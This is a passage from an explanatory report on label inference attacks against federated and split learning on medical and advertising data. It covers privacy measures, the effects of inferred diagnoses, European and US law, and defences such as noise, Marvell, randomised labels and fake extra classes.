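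At ε = 10, with hardly any noise, the attack got nearly 100% of the labels right. In the noisiest two-class setting, the features carried almost no information about the label. The class centres were about 1.4 apart and each feature's random variation had a standard deviation of 100, so the Bayes classifier would be right only slightly more than half the time. The attacker's advantage of nearly 0.5 came from memorisation, which is easy for a model with as many features as records.

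The second test used a million Criteo records showing whether a user clicked on an advertisement. About 97% of the labels were "no click", so always answering "no click" is about 97% accurate. Wu and colleagues therefore weighted the score so that each class counted for half. In a sample of 1,000 records with 30 clicks, each correct "click" earns 16.7 points and each correct "no click" earns 0.52. Always answering "no click" earns 500 points out of 1,000, or 0.5, and so does always answering "click".

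The best weighted score of any model on new records, 0.676, served as the estimate for the Bayes classifier. At ε = 8, the attack scored only slightly higher. At ε = 2 and below, its advantage was negative, although its unweighted accuracy was still about 97% because it answered "no click" almost every time.

The negative advantage is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an attacker can always ignore the model. It shows only that this attack was poor. At ε = 2 and below, the private models were also useless, since none had a lower log-loss than the 0.135 from predicting a 3% chance of a click for everyone. Wu and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack could come closer to their limit. However, 0.676 is probably lower than the true Bayes score, and a higher baseline would make this attack's advantage even smaller.

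### Does the attacker already have the features?

Not everyone accepts the Bayes baseline. *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) warned that an attacker can "un-noise" protected labels by combining them with the features, which makes the guarantee much weaker than it appears. *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) develops the objection with the example of a hospital that publishes X-rays for a machine-learning contest. Neither the X-rays nor the diagnoses are public beforehand. If the hospital adds noise to the diagnoses but releases the X-rays unchanged, anyone with a good model can infer the diagnosis from the image. Patients would object to this even though the X-rays alone revealed their diagnoses.

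Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore count whatever the released features reveal about a label as part of the leak. Their definition requires the release to look similar even when a person's label changes along with the features that go with it. An attacker facing a sufficiently private release can then do little better than always guessing the most common label, so that is the right baseline. Randomised response on the labels alone can fail this definition completely. Busa-Fekete and colleagues propose replacing some of the real records with realistic synthetic ones. In their experiments, this made label inference much harder while the trained model stayed nearly as accurate on new people.

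Wu and colleagues agree that the baseline depends on what the attacker has. They estimate that an attacker with no CIFAR-10 labels can guess them with more than 80% accuracy if it has the images, and with 10% accuracy if it doesn't. If the features are secret, they recommend ordinary differential privacy, which protects the whole record and limits the attacker's advantage over the lower baseline by the same formula.

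In vertical training, the feature party already has its own features, so the natural baseline for hospital B is the Bayes baseline, meaning the best prediction from B's scans alone. Suppose B's scans give 85% accuracy and the scans of both hospitals together give 92%. If B learns the joint model's prediction for each patient, it can reach 92% without any leak of the training labels. The extra 7 points come from A's scans, and label differential privacy doesn't limit them, because its definition compares datasets with identical features. To patients, it hardly matters whether the leak comes from the labels or from A's scans. An evaluation that uses a classifier trained on everyone's features as the baseline would miss this leak.

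### Additive and multiplicative advantage

The advantage in the formulas above is additive, since it subtracts one accuracy from another. Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, calculate it exactly for randomised response. Let η be the probability, given a person's features, that the label is "yes", and let π = 1/(1 + e^ε) be the probability of a flip. The advantage for that person is

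min(η, 1 − η) − π, if η lies between π and 1 − π

and zero otherwise. The best attacker believes the noisy label only when the features leave enough doubt, and otherwise ignores it. On one of their datasets the advantage at ε = 1 was 0.00095, compared with Wu and colleagues' general limit of 0.46, because the features already made most labels fairly certain.

An attacker can learn something about a label even when the additive advantage is zero. Suppose a person's features suggest a 2% chance of "yes", and the noisy label at ε = 1 is "yes". The odds of "yes" rise from 0.020 to 0.055, so its probability rises to 5.3%. The best guess is still "no", so the additive advantage is zero, although the attacker now considers "yes" more than twice as likely as before. Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure this shift with a multiplicative advantage, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Under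 label differential privacy, it always lies between −ε and ε.

| Chance of "yes" from the features | Additive advantage at ε = 1 | Chance of "yes" after a noisy "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.231 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.031 | 54% |
| 10% | 0 | 23% |
| 2% | 0 | 5.3% |

The two measures also allow a comparison between randomised response and aggregation, which has no ε. In aggregation, the label party puts records into random groups of k and reveals only the share of positive labels in each group. Apple and Google have proposed forms of aggregation for measuring advertisements. The attacker knows each record's features and group.

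If the features carry no information about the labels and half the labels are positive, groups of eight give the attacker an additive advantage of 0.14, which is less than randomised response gives at ε = 1. The advantage shrinks roughly as 1/√k as the group size k grows. If only 3% of the labels are positive, the additive advantage for groups of eight is practically zero.

The multiplicative measure gives a very different result for the same groups. With 3% positives, 78% of the groups contain no positive label. A reported share of zero reveals all eight labels with certainty, so the multiplicative advantage is infinite. When half the labels are positive, only one group in 256 is all positive, but a company with a billion groups would still expose every label in about 4 million of them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues argue that such cases should count as system failures, and that the group size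 must grow with the number of records to make them rare.

They then compared how accurate a model each method allowed at a given level of leakage. One dataset contained 11 million simulated particle collisions with fairly balanced classes, and the other contained advertising clicks, which are rare. By the additive measure, randomised response and aggregation were about equally good. By the multiplicative measure, randomised response was better on both datasets, and by a wider margin on the clicks. It was better even though they used the 98th percentile of the multiplicative advantage instead of the maximum, to exclude infinite values, which favoured aggregation. Adding noise to the group shares removed the infinite values but gave no better trade-off than randomised response.

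Neither measure reflects what a label means. Most people would find a leaked click more revealing than a leaked "no click", and a leaked positive diagnosis more revealing than a negative one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave this problem open. They also warn that their estimates are wrong if the attacker has substantial outside information or if several procedures use the same data. Joint training reuses the data in every pass, because the label party computes a new gradient from the same label each time.

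### How weak leaks add up

For training to work, the messages to the feature party have to depend on the label. With two classes, for example, the residual p − y differs by exactly 1 between the labels for a given prediction p. Unless the messages for the two labels follow exactly the same probability distribution, some attacker can do better than chance. For balanced labels, the best guess from one message is right with probability ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. TV is zero only if the messages carry no information about the label.

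Suppose the label party disguises each gradient by mixing it with others, so that a record's own residual makes up only a tenth of the number it sends. The rest varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.4. The two labels then shift the number by 0.1, which is 0.25 standard deviations. If the attacker uses this number as its score, the leak AUC is

Φ(0.25/√2) ≈ 0.57

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a value. For balanced labels the attacker's best guess is right 55% of the time. A label party that tested this defence on a single batch might consider it safe.

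Now suppose that the attacker saves the number from each pass through the data and averages the numbers for each record. The shift stays at 0.1, but the random part shrinks by a factor of √n after n passes, so the two classes are 0.25 × √n standard deviations apart:

| Independent looks at the same record | Distance between the classes, in standard deviations | Leak AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
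| 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.9998 |

After 100 observations, the attacker's best guess is right 89% of the time, but leak AUC would still be 0.57 if computed batch by batch, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

In practice, looks at the same record are not independent. The record's features are the same in every pass, and the top model changes only a little between passes, so much of the noise in the record's score repeats from one pass to the next. Averaging reduces only the noise that changes. If a tenth of the noise variance is fixed for each record and the rest is independent across looks, the AUC after 100 looks is 0.70 instead of 0.96, and no number of looks can raise it above 0.71. If half the variance is fixed, the AUC after 100 looks is only 0.60.

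The size of the signal also changes over time. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that the gradients of different classes become more alike as training settles, so late passes may add little. For these reasons, the figures for independent looks describe an attacker's best case. The actual figures depend on how much of the variation repeats, which the label party can measure on its own records.

Noise averages out most reliably when the label party deliberately adds it afresh in each round. If it applies randomised response with ε = 0.1 in every pass, a single noisy label is right 52.5% of the time, but the majority of 100 noisy labels is right 69% of the time. The privacy guarantee weakens accordingly. If each of 100 rounds satisfies label differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the simplest rule adds the values up and gives ε = 10 for the whole training run. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*,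 a course reading list, names the papers behind more refined rules, one of which gives about 5.9 in exchange for a slack of δ = 0.00001. At either value the limit on advantage exceeds 0.99, so a label party that advertises "ε = 0.1" per round has promised very little protection for the full set of messages. The attacker in the example does much less damage than this limit allows because the rules cover the worst case.

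Noise drawn only once can't be averaged away for a single patient. If the label party flips 27% of the labels before training and uses the flipped labels in every round, all its messages depend on the same noisy labels. An attacker who averages over many passes may learn a patient's noisy label with certainty, but that label is still wrong 27% of the time. In differential privacy, the rest of the training counts as post-processing, meaning any calculation that uses only the protected output. Kulynych and colleagues note that their general form of the guarantee holds after any post-processing, and the same is true of label differential privacy. The flips do cancel out across many patients, which is why they didn't stop the spectral attack.

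This protection covers only messages computed from the noisy labels. If the label party also reports the model's loss on the true labels after each round, those scores are not post-processing of the noisy labels, so they need their own privacy guarantee.

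## When the label is a diagnosis

Suppose 10,000 patients are in a joint project and 100 of them have a certain condition. Hospital B's attack flags 60% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, which is 60 ill patients and 990 healthy ones. Of the 1,050 patients flagged, 5.7% have the condition, compared with 1% of patients picked at random.

The attack classifies 60 ill and 8,910 healthy patients correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89.7%. Calling all 10,000 patients healthy would be more accurate, at 99%, even though a patient the attack flags is almost six times as likely to be ill as an average patient.

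B can also flag only the patients with the highest scores. Suppose this stricter cut-off flags 10% of the ill and 0.1% of the healthy, or about 10 people from each group. B's accuracy is 99.0%, the same as for calling everyone healthy, but B now has a list of about 20 patients, half of whom are ill, compared with 1 in 100 patients overall.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule. The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the odds before the attack, multiplied by the share of ill patients flagged and divided by the share of healthy patients flagged. Here the odds start at 1 to 99. The first cut-off multiplies them by 6 and the second by 100. The table gives the share of flagged patients who are ill, for conditions of different rarity.

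| Patients with the condition | Flags 60% of the ill, 10% of the healthy | Flags 10% of the ill, 0.1% of the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 40% | 92% |

### Figures a hospital should ask for

Leak AUC is better than accuracy because it doesn't depend on how rare the condition is, but it averages over every possible cut-off. An attack that passes through both of the points above has a leak AUC of about 0.75 if straight lines connect them. Another attack, whose scores for ill and healthy patients follow normal curves of equal width, could have the same AUC. At the strict cut-off, it would catch only 1.6% of the ill patients, and about 14% of its flags would be right, compared with 50% for the first attack.

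A hospital should therefore ask what share of the ill patients an attack finds when it flags at most one healthy patient in a thousand. It should then work out how many patients the attack would name correctly and incorrectly for its own condition, and compare this with what the partner could have guessed from its own records. The test needs many more than 1,000 healthy patients, because 0.1% of 1,000 is one person, and a slight change in that person's score would completely change the result. Tests are also a poor guide when the disease is common in the data, as in the breast-tissue collection that Fu and colleagues used, where about 28% of the patches show cancer.

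Rarity doesn't protect patients against every attack. *Combined Federated and Split Learning in Edge Computing for Ubiquitous Intelligence* describes how the norm attack exploits classes of very unequal size, and a rare disease produces such classes. If 1% of patients are ill, an ill patient's gradient row can be 99 times as long as a healthy patient's early in training. Nearly every patient at the top of B's ranking would then be ill. The low percentages in the table are realistic for weak attacks, such as those on a trained model or on noisy gradients, but they don't show that patients are safe when the label party sends gradients in the clear.

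### What wrong flags do

The longer list names 990 healthy people and 60 who are ill, a ratio of more than 16 to 1. The healthy people may be treated the same way as those who are ill, and they have less chance to correct the mistake, because their medical records contain no test result to dispute and they don't know the list exists. If the condition is HIV or a psychiatric illness, a denial may not convince an employer or a relative who has already heard the rumour.

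How accurate a list has to be depends on who uses it. A blackmailer has to be right about a particular person and would use the short list, but an insurer can profit from the long one. Of the 8,950 patients without a flag, 40 (0.45%) are ill, so the flagged group's risk is nearly 13 times as high. An insurer that turned away everyone with a flag would avoid 60% of the cases by refusing 10.5% of applicants, and 94% of the people it refused would be healthy. An employer with many applicants for each job could do the same and lose almost nothing.

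Advertisers can use even less accurate inferences. Showing an advertisement for a drug to 1,050 people, 60 of whom have the disease, is much cheaper than showing it to all 10,000. The advertisement can itself cause harm, for instance when it appears on a computer that a family shares.

### The brain-tumour study

Onireti, Shukla and Das (2025), in *Splitting smarter*, tested label inference on labels that are diagnoses. Their network sorts brain MRI scans into four classes: no tumour, glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour. They used 7,023 images from three public datasets, 1,311 of them for testing. They trained the network by split federated learning, in which several hospitals run one part of a network, a main server runs the other, and a second server averages the hospitals' parts. The trained model classified 95% of the test images correctly.

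The attack recovered 100% of the labels. When Onireti and colleagues added noise from the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, the attack's accuracy fell to 0%. With exponential noise, accuracy was 68%. They conclude that differential privacy offers robust protection for patients.

The paper contradicts itself on who holds the labels. Its abstract criticises earlier work for assuming that the hospitals have them, but its description of the training gives every hospital its scans "along with their corresponding labels". In the formula for the attack, a scan passes through the part called the server and then the part called the client, which would put the scans with the server and the labels with the client. If the hospitals hold both scans and labels, only the server has anything to infer, but if a separate organisation holds the labels, the hospitals are the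 attackers. A hospital couldn't tell from the paper which of these risks applies to it.

The 100% is also easy to explain because, according to Onireti and colleagues, the attacker's copy of the hidden part of the network is identical to the original. The attack, which comes from UnSplit, tries each label on that copy. The true label reproduces the real gradient exactly and no other label does, so the attack can't fail. It would work equally well on pictures of random dots. A real attacker would have to guess the hidden weights, and wouldn't normally receive the gradients that UnSplit's formula needs.

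The score of 0% is stranger, because guessing at random among four classes is right about 25% of the time, and naming any one class for every test image would be right at least 23% of the time. A random guesser would miss all 1,311 images with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁴. So if the attack really answered for every image and was always wrong, its answers contained information about the labels. An attacker who knew this could rule out the class the attack named and pick from the other three, which would be right a third of the time. With only two classes, the attacker could get every label right by reversing the answers.

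More likely, the noise broke the attack program. A single enormous value can make the mismatch impossible to calculate for all four labels, and the program would then return no valid answer, which counts as wrong. Another possibility is a small sample, since the paper says the simulation used a subset of the test images and gives no count for the runs with noise. With ten images, random guessing would get them all wrong about 6% of the time.

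Even a believable score of 25% would show only that this attack had failed. An attacker that combined messages from several passes, or used its own trained model, might do better. The method also restores the model's initial parameters after every training step to keep noise from accumulating. If this removes the noise, the finished model has no protection against model completion.

Onireti and colleagues don't report the amount of noise, a value of ε or the accuracy of the protected model. Without the amount, their ranking of noise types means little, because a lot of exponential noise can hide more than a little Cauchy noise. They do point out that exponential noise is always positive, so an attacker can estimate the average shift and correct for it. They also warn that Cauchy noise may harm the model's performance, and a hospital would need to know whether the protected model can still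 recognise a tumour.

### Patients whom the average hides

The best evidence on how privacy risk varies between patients comes from a study of a different attack, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a certain person. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used seven clinical datasets of images, heart tracings and hospital records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and about 100 had not. A record's score is the probability that a model that has seen it is more confident about it than a model that hasn't, so a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

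On average, the attack was barely better than guessing, but for some patients it was nearly perfect. In a set of skin photographs, no patient had a score of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large network pretrained on 14 million ordinary pictures. Each patient's score is that of their most exposed record, which slightly inflates the figures for people with many records. But chance variation with 100 models on each side is only about 0.04, so it can't explain scores near 1.

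Some groups of patients were overrepresented among the most exposed. In an emergency department dataset, Knolle and colleagues looked at the 1% of records with the highest scores. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared there more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often.

Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other attacks expose patients as unevenly. Label inference seems likely to, because a model that has memorised a patient's record has probably memorised the label with it. One of their tests also resembles vertical training, where a feature party holds only some of a patient's columns. They gave the attacker only part of each record, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, or one of the twelve signals in a heart tracing, and some patients remained highly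 exposed. A hospital that tests for label leaks should therefore check the results for each patient, especially patients with rare conditions.

Membership alone can also reveal the diagnosis. Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021), in *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give the example of a study of people with HIV, where finding out that someone took part reveals their status. Membership is easier to learn in vertical training than through Knolle and colleagues' attack. If a clinic invites a pharmacy chain to a project that covers only its HIV patients, the pharmacy learns from ordinary record matching which of its customers have HIV. This happens before the first round of training, so protecting the gradients can't prevent it. The clinic would have to hide which records match or include patients without HIV.

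### Vertical projects with real patients

Few vertical health projects have used real patient records. In *Secure and Private Vertical Federated Learning for Predicting Personalized CVA Outcomes*, Allaart, Makkes and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data from 825 stroke patients who went from St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands to three rehabilitation clinics. The label was how well a patient could function three months after the stroke. Combining the hospital and clinic data gave better predictions than using either set alone. Allaart and colleagues encrypted the label party's part of the training to stop labels and data from leaking, which took more computation but didn't change the quality of the predictions. The encryption protects the messages sent during training, but a clinic might still learn something from the finished model, depending on who keeps which part of it.

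In *VALORIS*, Camirand Lemyre, Domingue and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 97 children with chronic kidney disease at the Necker hospital in Paris. One of the hospital's systems held the label (kidney failure within two years), age, sex and two kidney measurements, and another held blood results. After each system sends numbers to the other once, both can compute a logistic regression. The results differed from those of an ordinary analysis of the pooled data by less than 0.0001. VERTIGO, an earlier method for the same kind of analysis, sends the label to every participant, so participants don't need to infer it.

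Before the label system sends anything, VALORIS checks that every child's outcome could have been different without contradicting the numbers the other system will receive. All the analyses passed, including one of 13,677 hospital patients in which the label was death. The check keeps an attacker from being certain of a label, but not from guessing it with high confidence. If 1,000 combinations of outcomes fit the numbers and one child has kidney failure in 999 of them, the check still passes. It also assumes that the attacker has no outside information. The main case involved two systems in one hospital, where neither side had much reason to attack the other.

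Van Egmond and colleagues ran their pilot on the organisations' own test systems, but with artificial records, so no patient's label was at risk. Another Dutch project, CARRIER, links health data with socio-economic data from Statistics Netherlands. In his doctoral thesis from that project, *Privacy Preserving Vertically Partitioned Federated Learning*, Van Daalen (2025) calls methods for vertical data rare and often underdeveloped. He adds that even when the software is ready, it takes time to convince lawyers, IT departments and managers, and then to set up servers and agree on a common vocabulary.

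In some health designs, the label isn't secret. *Privacy preserving vertical distributed learning for health data* (2023) splits the columns of a public intensive-care database between sites, and every site trains against the same label, such as death in hospital. The system uses noise to hide each site's predictions from the central server. A diagnosis can also be a feature rather than the label. In the insurance-fraud simulation by K R and colleagues, the hospital's features include up to ten diagnosis codes per claim, so testing only for label leakage would miss the most sensitive columns.

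Horizontal projects are more common in medicine, but most of these are simulations too. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* covers 68 studies, of which six ran across real institutions. In 36 of the 68, the only privacy protection was keeping the images where they were, so whoever runs the server could infer label counts.

Nobody appears to have reported a label inference attack on a working health project. This is weak evidence of safety, because the victim of an honest-but-curious partner would not notice anything. A simpler reason for the lack of reports is that there are so few projects to attack.

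### Inferred diagnoses under European law

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and health data as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. Neither article distinguishes between a diagnosis that a doctor made and one that a program inferred. If hospital B attaches "cancer" to a patient's name, it is processing health data, and her agreement to the joint project does not cover that.

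It is less obvious whether the training messages are health data before anyone attacks them. The closest ruling of the EU's Court of Justice is case C-184/20, from August 2022. A Lithuanian law required officials to declare their interests on a public website, including the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation. The Court decided that Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, by comparison or deduction. A gradient row whose negative entry marks the diagnosis seems to fit that description well.

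In its 2023 judgment on Meta's use of data from other websites (C-252/21), the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The 990 healthy people on B's list would therefore have the same protection as the 60 who are ill. In its 2024 Lindenapotheke judgment (C-21/23), the Court held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A probability can thus be enough, but the Court set no minimum, so it is unclear whether a message that raises the estimated probability that a patient is ill from 1% to 5.7% would qualify. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled on training messages of any kind.

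Replacing names with codes helps the label party very little. In September 2025 the Court held, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board (C-413/23 P), that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR. But a feature party with a matched list knows whom each row describes, so the messages are personal data for that party under both the ruling and the proposal. A server in horizontal training has no such list, so it has a better argument that the messages aren't personal data, except when a batch is so small that the label counts identify someone.

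The main guidance on the trained model is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting the training subjects' data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators judge this case by case and can take into account how well the model withstands known attacks. A bottom model that predicts the labels of its training patients much better than those of new patients would be hard to defend as anonymous.

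The Opinion concerns the people in the training data, so a model could pass its test and still predict cancer from a new patient's MRI scan. That prediction is health data about her. The law is stricter here than the advantage measure, which doesn't count a guess from general medical knowledge as a leak. An attack with zero advantage over the Bayes classifier can still produce a list of predicted diagnoses that B has no right to make.

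Scheibner and colleagues argue that encrypted messages count as anonymous if no single site can decrypt them. This is reasonable for the messages, but it doesn't extend to a model that one party receives unencrypted at the end. They also point out that EU countries may add their own conditions for health data, so the same project may need different safeguards in different countries.

### The position in the United States

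Whether HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to an inferred diagnosis depends on who holds it. The law binds health care providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and contractors that handle data for any of these. It protects information that identifies a person and relates to their past, present or future health, which can include inferred diagnoses. HIPAA therefore limits what a hospital or health insurer may do with a diagnosis it infers in a joint project, but it generally doesn't apply to a maker of fitness trackers that infers the same diagnosis for its own purposes.

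HIPAA lets organisations share data freely once they have removed the identifying details, either by deleting 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Messages in vertical training seem unlikely to meet either standard when the recipient has a list that connects each row to a patient.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Washington State's 2023 My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission took action against GoodRx, a prescription discount service, for passing users' health information to Facebook and Google for advertising. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The case involved ordinary data sharing, not an attack, but it shows that health labels are valuable to advertisers.

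US health insurers may not refuse people or charge them more because of an existing illness, so a stolen diagnosis is of limited use to them in setting prices. Companies that sell life, disability or long-term-care insurance generally may take health into account. Employers may not reject a qualified applicant because of a disability, and the law restricts the medical questions they can ask. An employer can get around those restrictions by secretly inferring a diagnosis, since an applicant who never hears back has no way to find out that a prediction was the reason.

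## Defences and what each one costs

A label party rarely finds out about a label inference attack, so it has to protect its labels in advance. It can change the gradients it sends, the labels it trains on or the model its partner keeps. Each change lowers accuracy, adds computing time or reduces the partner's privacy, and none of them stops every attack.

### Noise, compression and rounding

Fu and colleagues tested four ways to alter the gradient rows before sending them:

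- Noise adds a random number from a Laplace distribution to every entry.
- Compression sends only the entries with the largest absolute values and replaces the rest with zero.
- Rounding divides the usual range of the entries into N equal steps and moves each entry to the nearest one. Sending only the signs, a common method in horizontal training, usually stopped the vertical model from learning.
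- Privacy-preserving deep learning, despite its general name, is a specific method. It picks entries at random, adds noise to them and keeps those above a threshold until it has collected a set share.

The table shows how the sign attack did against each of them on CIFAR-10, without a top model.

| Defence | Setting | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scale 0.0001 | 0.835 | 0.806 |
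| Noise | Scale 0.001 | 0.832 | 0.491 |
| Noise | Scale 0.01 | 0.719 | 0.245 |
| Compression | 75% | 0.825 | 0.9997 |
| Compression | 25% | 0.805 | 0.925 |
| Privacy-preserving deep learning | 50% of entries | 0.822 | 0.389 |
| Rounding | 24 steps | 0.815 | 0.976 |
| Rounding | 6 steps | 0.658 | 0.909 |

The compression percentages seem to be the share of entries kept, because the model learned nothing at 10%. Compression fails as a defence because the residuals for one record add up to zero. The one negative entry is as large in magnitude as all the positive entries together, so keeping the largest entries keeps it. Rounding fails because it rarely changes a sign.

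Noise looks much better, but the score of 0.491 may overstate its protection. Noise of 0.1 ruined the model, so the gradient entries must be far smaller than that, probably because the label party averages the loss over the batch. In a batch of 32, an untrained ten-class model gives the true class an entry of −0.9/32 = −0.028 and every other class 0.1/32 = 0.003. Noise of 0.001 can't hide that difference, so an attacker that reads the labels in the first pass would get nearly all of them. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.98, its entry shrinks to −0.0006, and the same noise hides it easily.

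A score of 0.389 can also be enough for the attacker to label groups of similar records. If the errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, then in a group of 1,000 similar records the true class would get about 389 guesses and each wrong class about 68, so the most common guess would give the group's true label. The attacker could then use these labels for model completion.

None of the four methods stopped the active form of model completion without a large drop in the joint model's performance. On CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's accuracy to about 0.25 lowered the joint model's accuracy from 0.81 to about 0.40 with privacy-preserving deep learning and to about 0.60 with rounding. Strong compression on the breast tissue images lowered the F1 scores of both the attacker and the joint model by about 0.30. On Criteo, compression had little effect on either. Noise of 0.001 slightly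 helped the attacker on CIFAR-10.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues found that the label enumeration attack also stayed accurate under noise of 0.1, a level that clearly damaged the joint model. Noise changes the similarity scores of the possible assignments, but the attack works as long as the correct one still ranks first. Compression had little effect on the attack's accuracy on the breast cancer and credit data, though strong compression reduced it on MNIST.

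### Marvell

With a top model and two classes, the label party has to hide both the length and direction of each row. Li and colleagues first tried adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. On the skin images, the direction attack's leak AUC stayed above 0.9 even when the total variance of the noise was more than 20 times the squared length of the longest row in the batch.

This happens because the noise is spread across all 1,600 dimensions of a row, while the two classes differ mainly along one line. When the noise's expected squared length is 20 times that of the longest row, its variance along any one line is only 20/1,600 = 0.0125 of that row's squared length, a standard deviation of about 11% of the row's length. The other 1,599 directions get nearly all the noise, which disturbs training without hiding the labels.

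Li and colleagues' simplest improvement, max_norm, adds noise only along each row's direction, just enough to make the row's expected squared length equal that of the longest row in the batch. It has no setting to tune and sometimes matched or beat the more elaborate method below. But the longest row gets no noise. If every buyer's row has length 0.95 and every non-buyer's has 0.05, the buyers' rows arrive unchanged while the non-buyers' lengths vary at random, so an attacker could look for rows of identical length. They warn that future attacks may break this method.

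Marvell chooses the noise for each class by solving an optimisation problem. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of the noisy rows for positive and negative records, V₁ and V₀ the total variance of the noise added to each class, and q the share of positives. Marvell minimises

K = KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ P₁)

subject to

q × V₁ + (1 − q) × V₀ ≤ s × ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the difference between the two classes' average rows and s sets the noise budget. Because the budget depends on Δ, it shrinks along with the gradients during training. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't push the feature party's weights in a wrong direction on average.

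For K below 4, no way of scoring a single noisy row can have a leak AUC above

½ + √K/2 − K/8

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance v between the two distributions to √K/2. At any threshold, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most v, so the area under the ROC curve is at most ½ + v − v²/2. Substituting √K/2 for v gives the bound.

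Li and colleagues assume that each class's rows follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Under this assumption, the best noise for each class has one strength along the line between the class averages and another in all other directions, so there are four numbers to find. Noise in the other directions helps only if one class naturally varies more than the other.

Suppose each row is a single number, −0.95 for buyers and 0.05 for everyone else. These values differ by 1, so a budget of s = 4 allows noise with a standard deviation of 2, which is 40 times the size of a non-buyer's entry. If both classes get the same noise, K is 1/4 and the bound on the attacker's AUC is 0.72, while the best attacker's actual AUC is 0.64.

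On the skin images, Marvell at s = 4 brought the leak AUC of both the norm and direction attacks near 0.5. It almost always leaked less than uniform noise for the same model quality, with a direction leak AUC of about 0.6 where uniform noise left more than 0.9. However, Marvell makes training slower or worse and adds calculations to every batch. According to *Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), these calculations slow split learning down.

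Marvell's bound covers one row at a time, and its noise is fresh in each pass, so an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over passes. In the example, the best AUC rises from 0.64 after one pass to 0.79 after five and 0.94 after 20. Marvell also handles only two classes and assumes that the attacker knows nothing about individual records. It did little against the spectral attack, which uses embeddings instead of gradients.

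### Randomised labels

A label party can instead add the noise to the labels before training. Li and colleagues rejected differential privacy because the feature party knows who is in each batch and receives a separate row for each person. That is a good objection to ordinary differential privacy, which hides whether someone took part, but a weaker one to label differential privacy, because the label party can flip some labels once and calculate every row from the resulting labels.

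A model trained on flipped labels learns the wrong probabilities, but the label party can correct them. If it flips a share π of the labels, a true probability p becomes π + (1 − 2π)p, and solving for p reverses the change. At ε = 1, π is 26.9%. If 3% of users click on an advertisement, about 28.3% of all labels are "click" after flipping, and the correction recovers the 3%.

The correction also magnifies random error. The table shows how many times more records the label party needs to estimate the share of positives in a group as precisely as it could with the true labels.

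| ε | Labels flipped | Extra records needed, 50% positive | Extra records needed, 3% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 times as many | 3,400 times as many |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 17 times | 136 times |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 times | 33 times |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 times | 7 times |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |

Randomised labels therefore harm the model most when positives are rare, as in advertising and screening for rare diseases. This fits the results of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, whose private models on a million Criteo records were useless at ε = 2 and below. Performance recovers with a larger ε, but the limit on the attacker's advantage soon becomes too loose to guarantee much.

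Of the defences covered here that change gradients or labels, only this one gives each label a mathematical guarantee that holds however many messages the attacker saves. It doesn't stop the spectral attack, and it can't stop a feature party from using a good bottom model to predict the labels of new people.

### Fake extra classes

SecDT, a defence by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, replaces the real classes with a larger number of fake ones. For example, if the real classes are "cancer" and "no cancer" and there are eight fake classes, each patient with cancer gets one of four fake labels at random, and each patient without cancer gets one of the other four. The parties train a model with eight classes, and only the label party knows which ones mean "cancer".

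The label party adds up the probabilities of the four fake classes for each diagnosis and picks the diagnosis with the higher total. This works better than taking the single most likely fake class. Suppose the "cancer" classes get 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, and the "no cancer" classes get 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The most likely class is a "no cancer" class, but the totals are 0.6 for cancer and 0.4 against. On MNIST, adding up the probabilities raised the joint model's accuracy from 72% to 98%.

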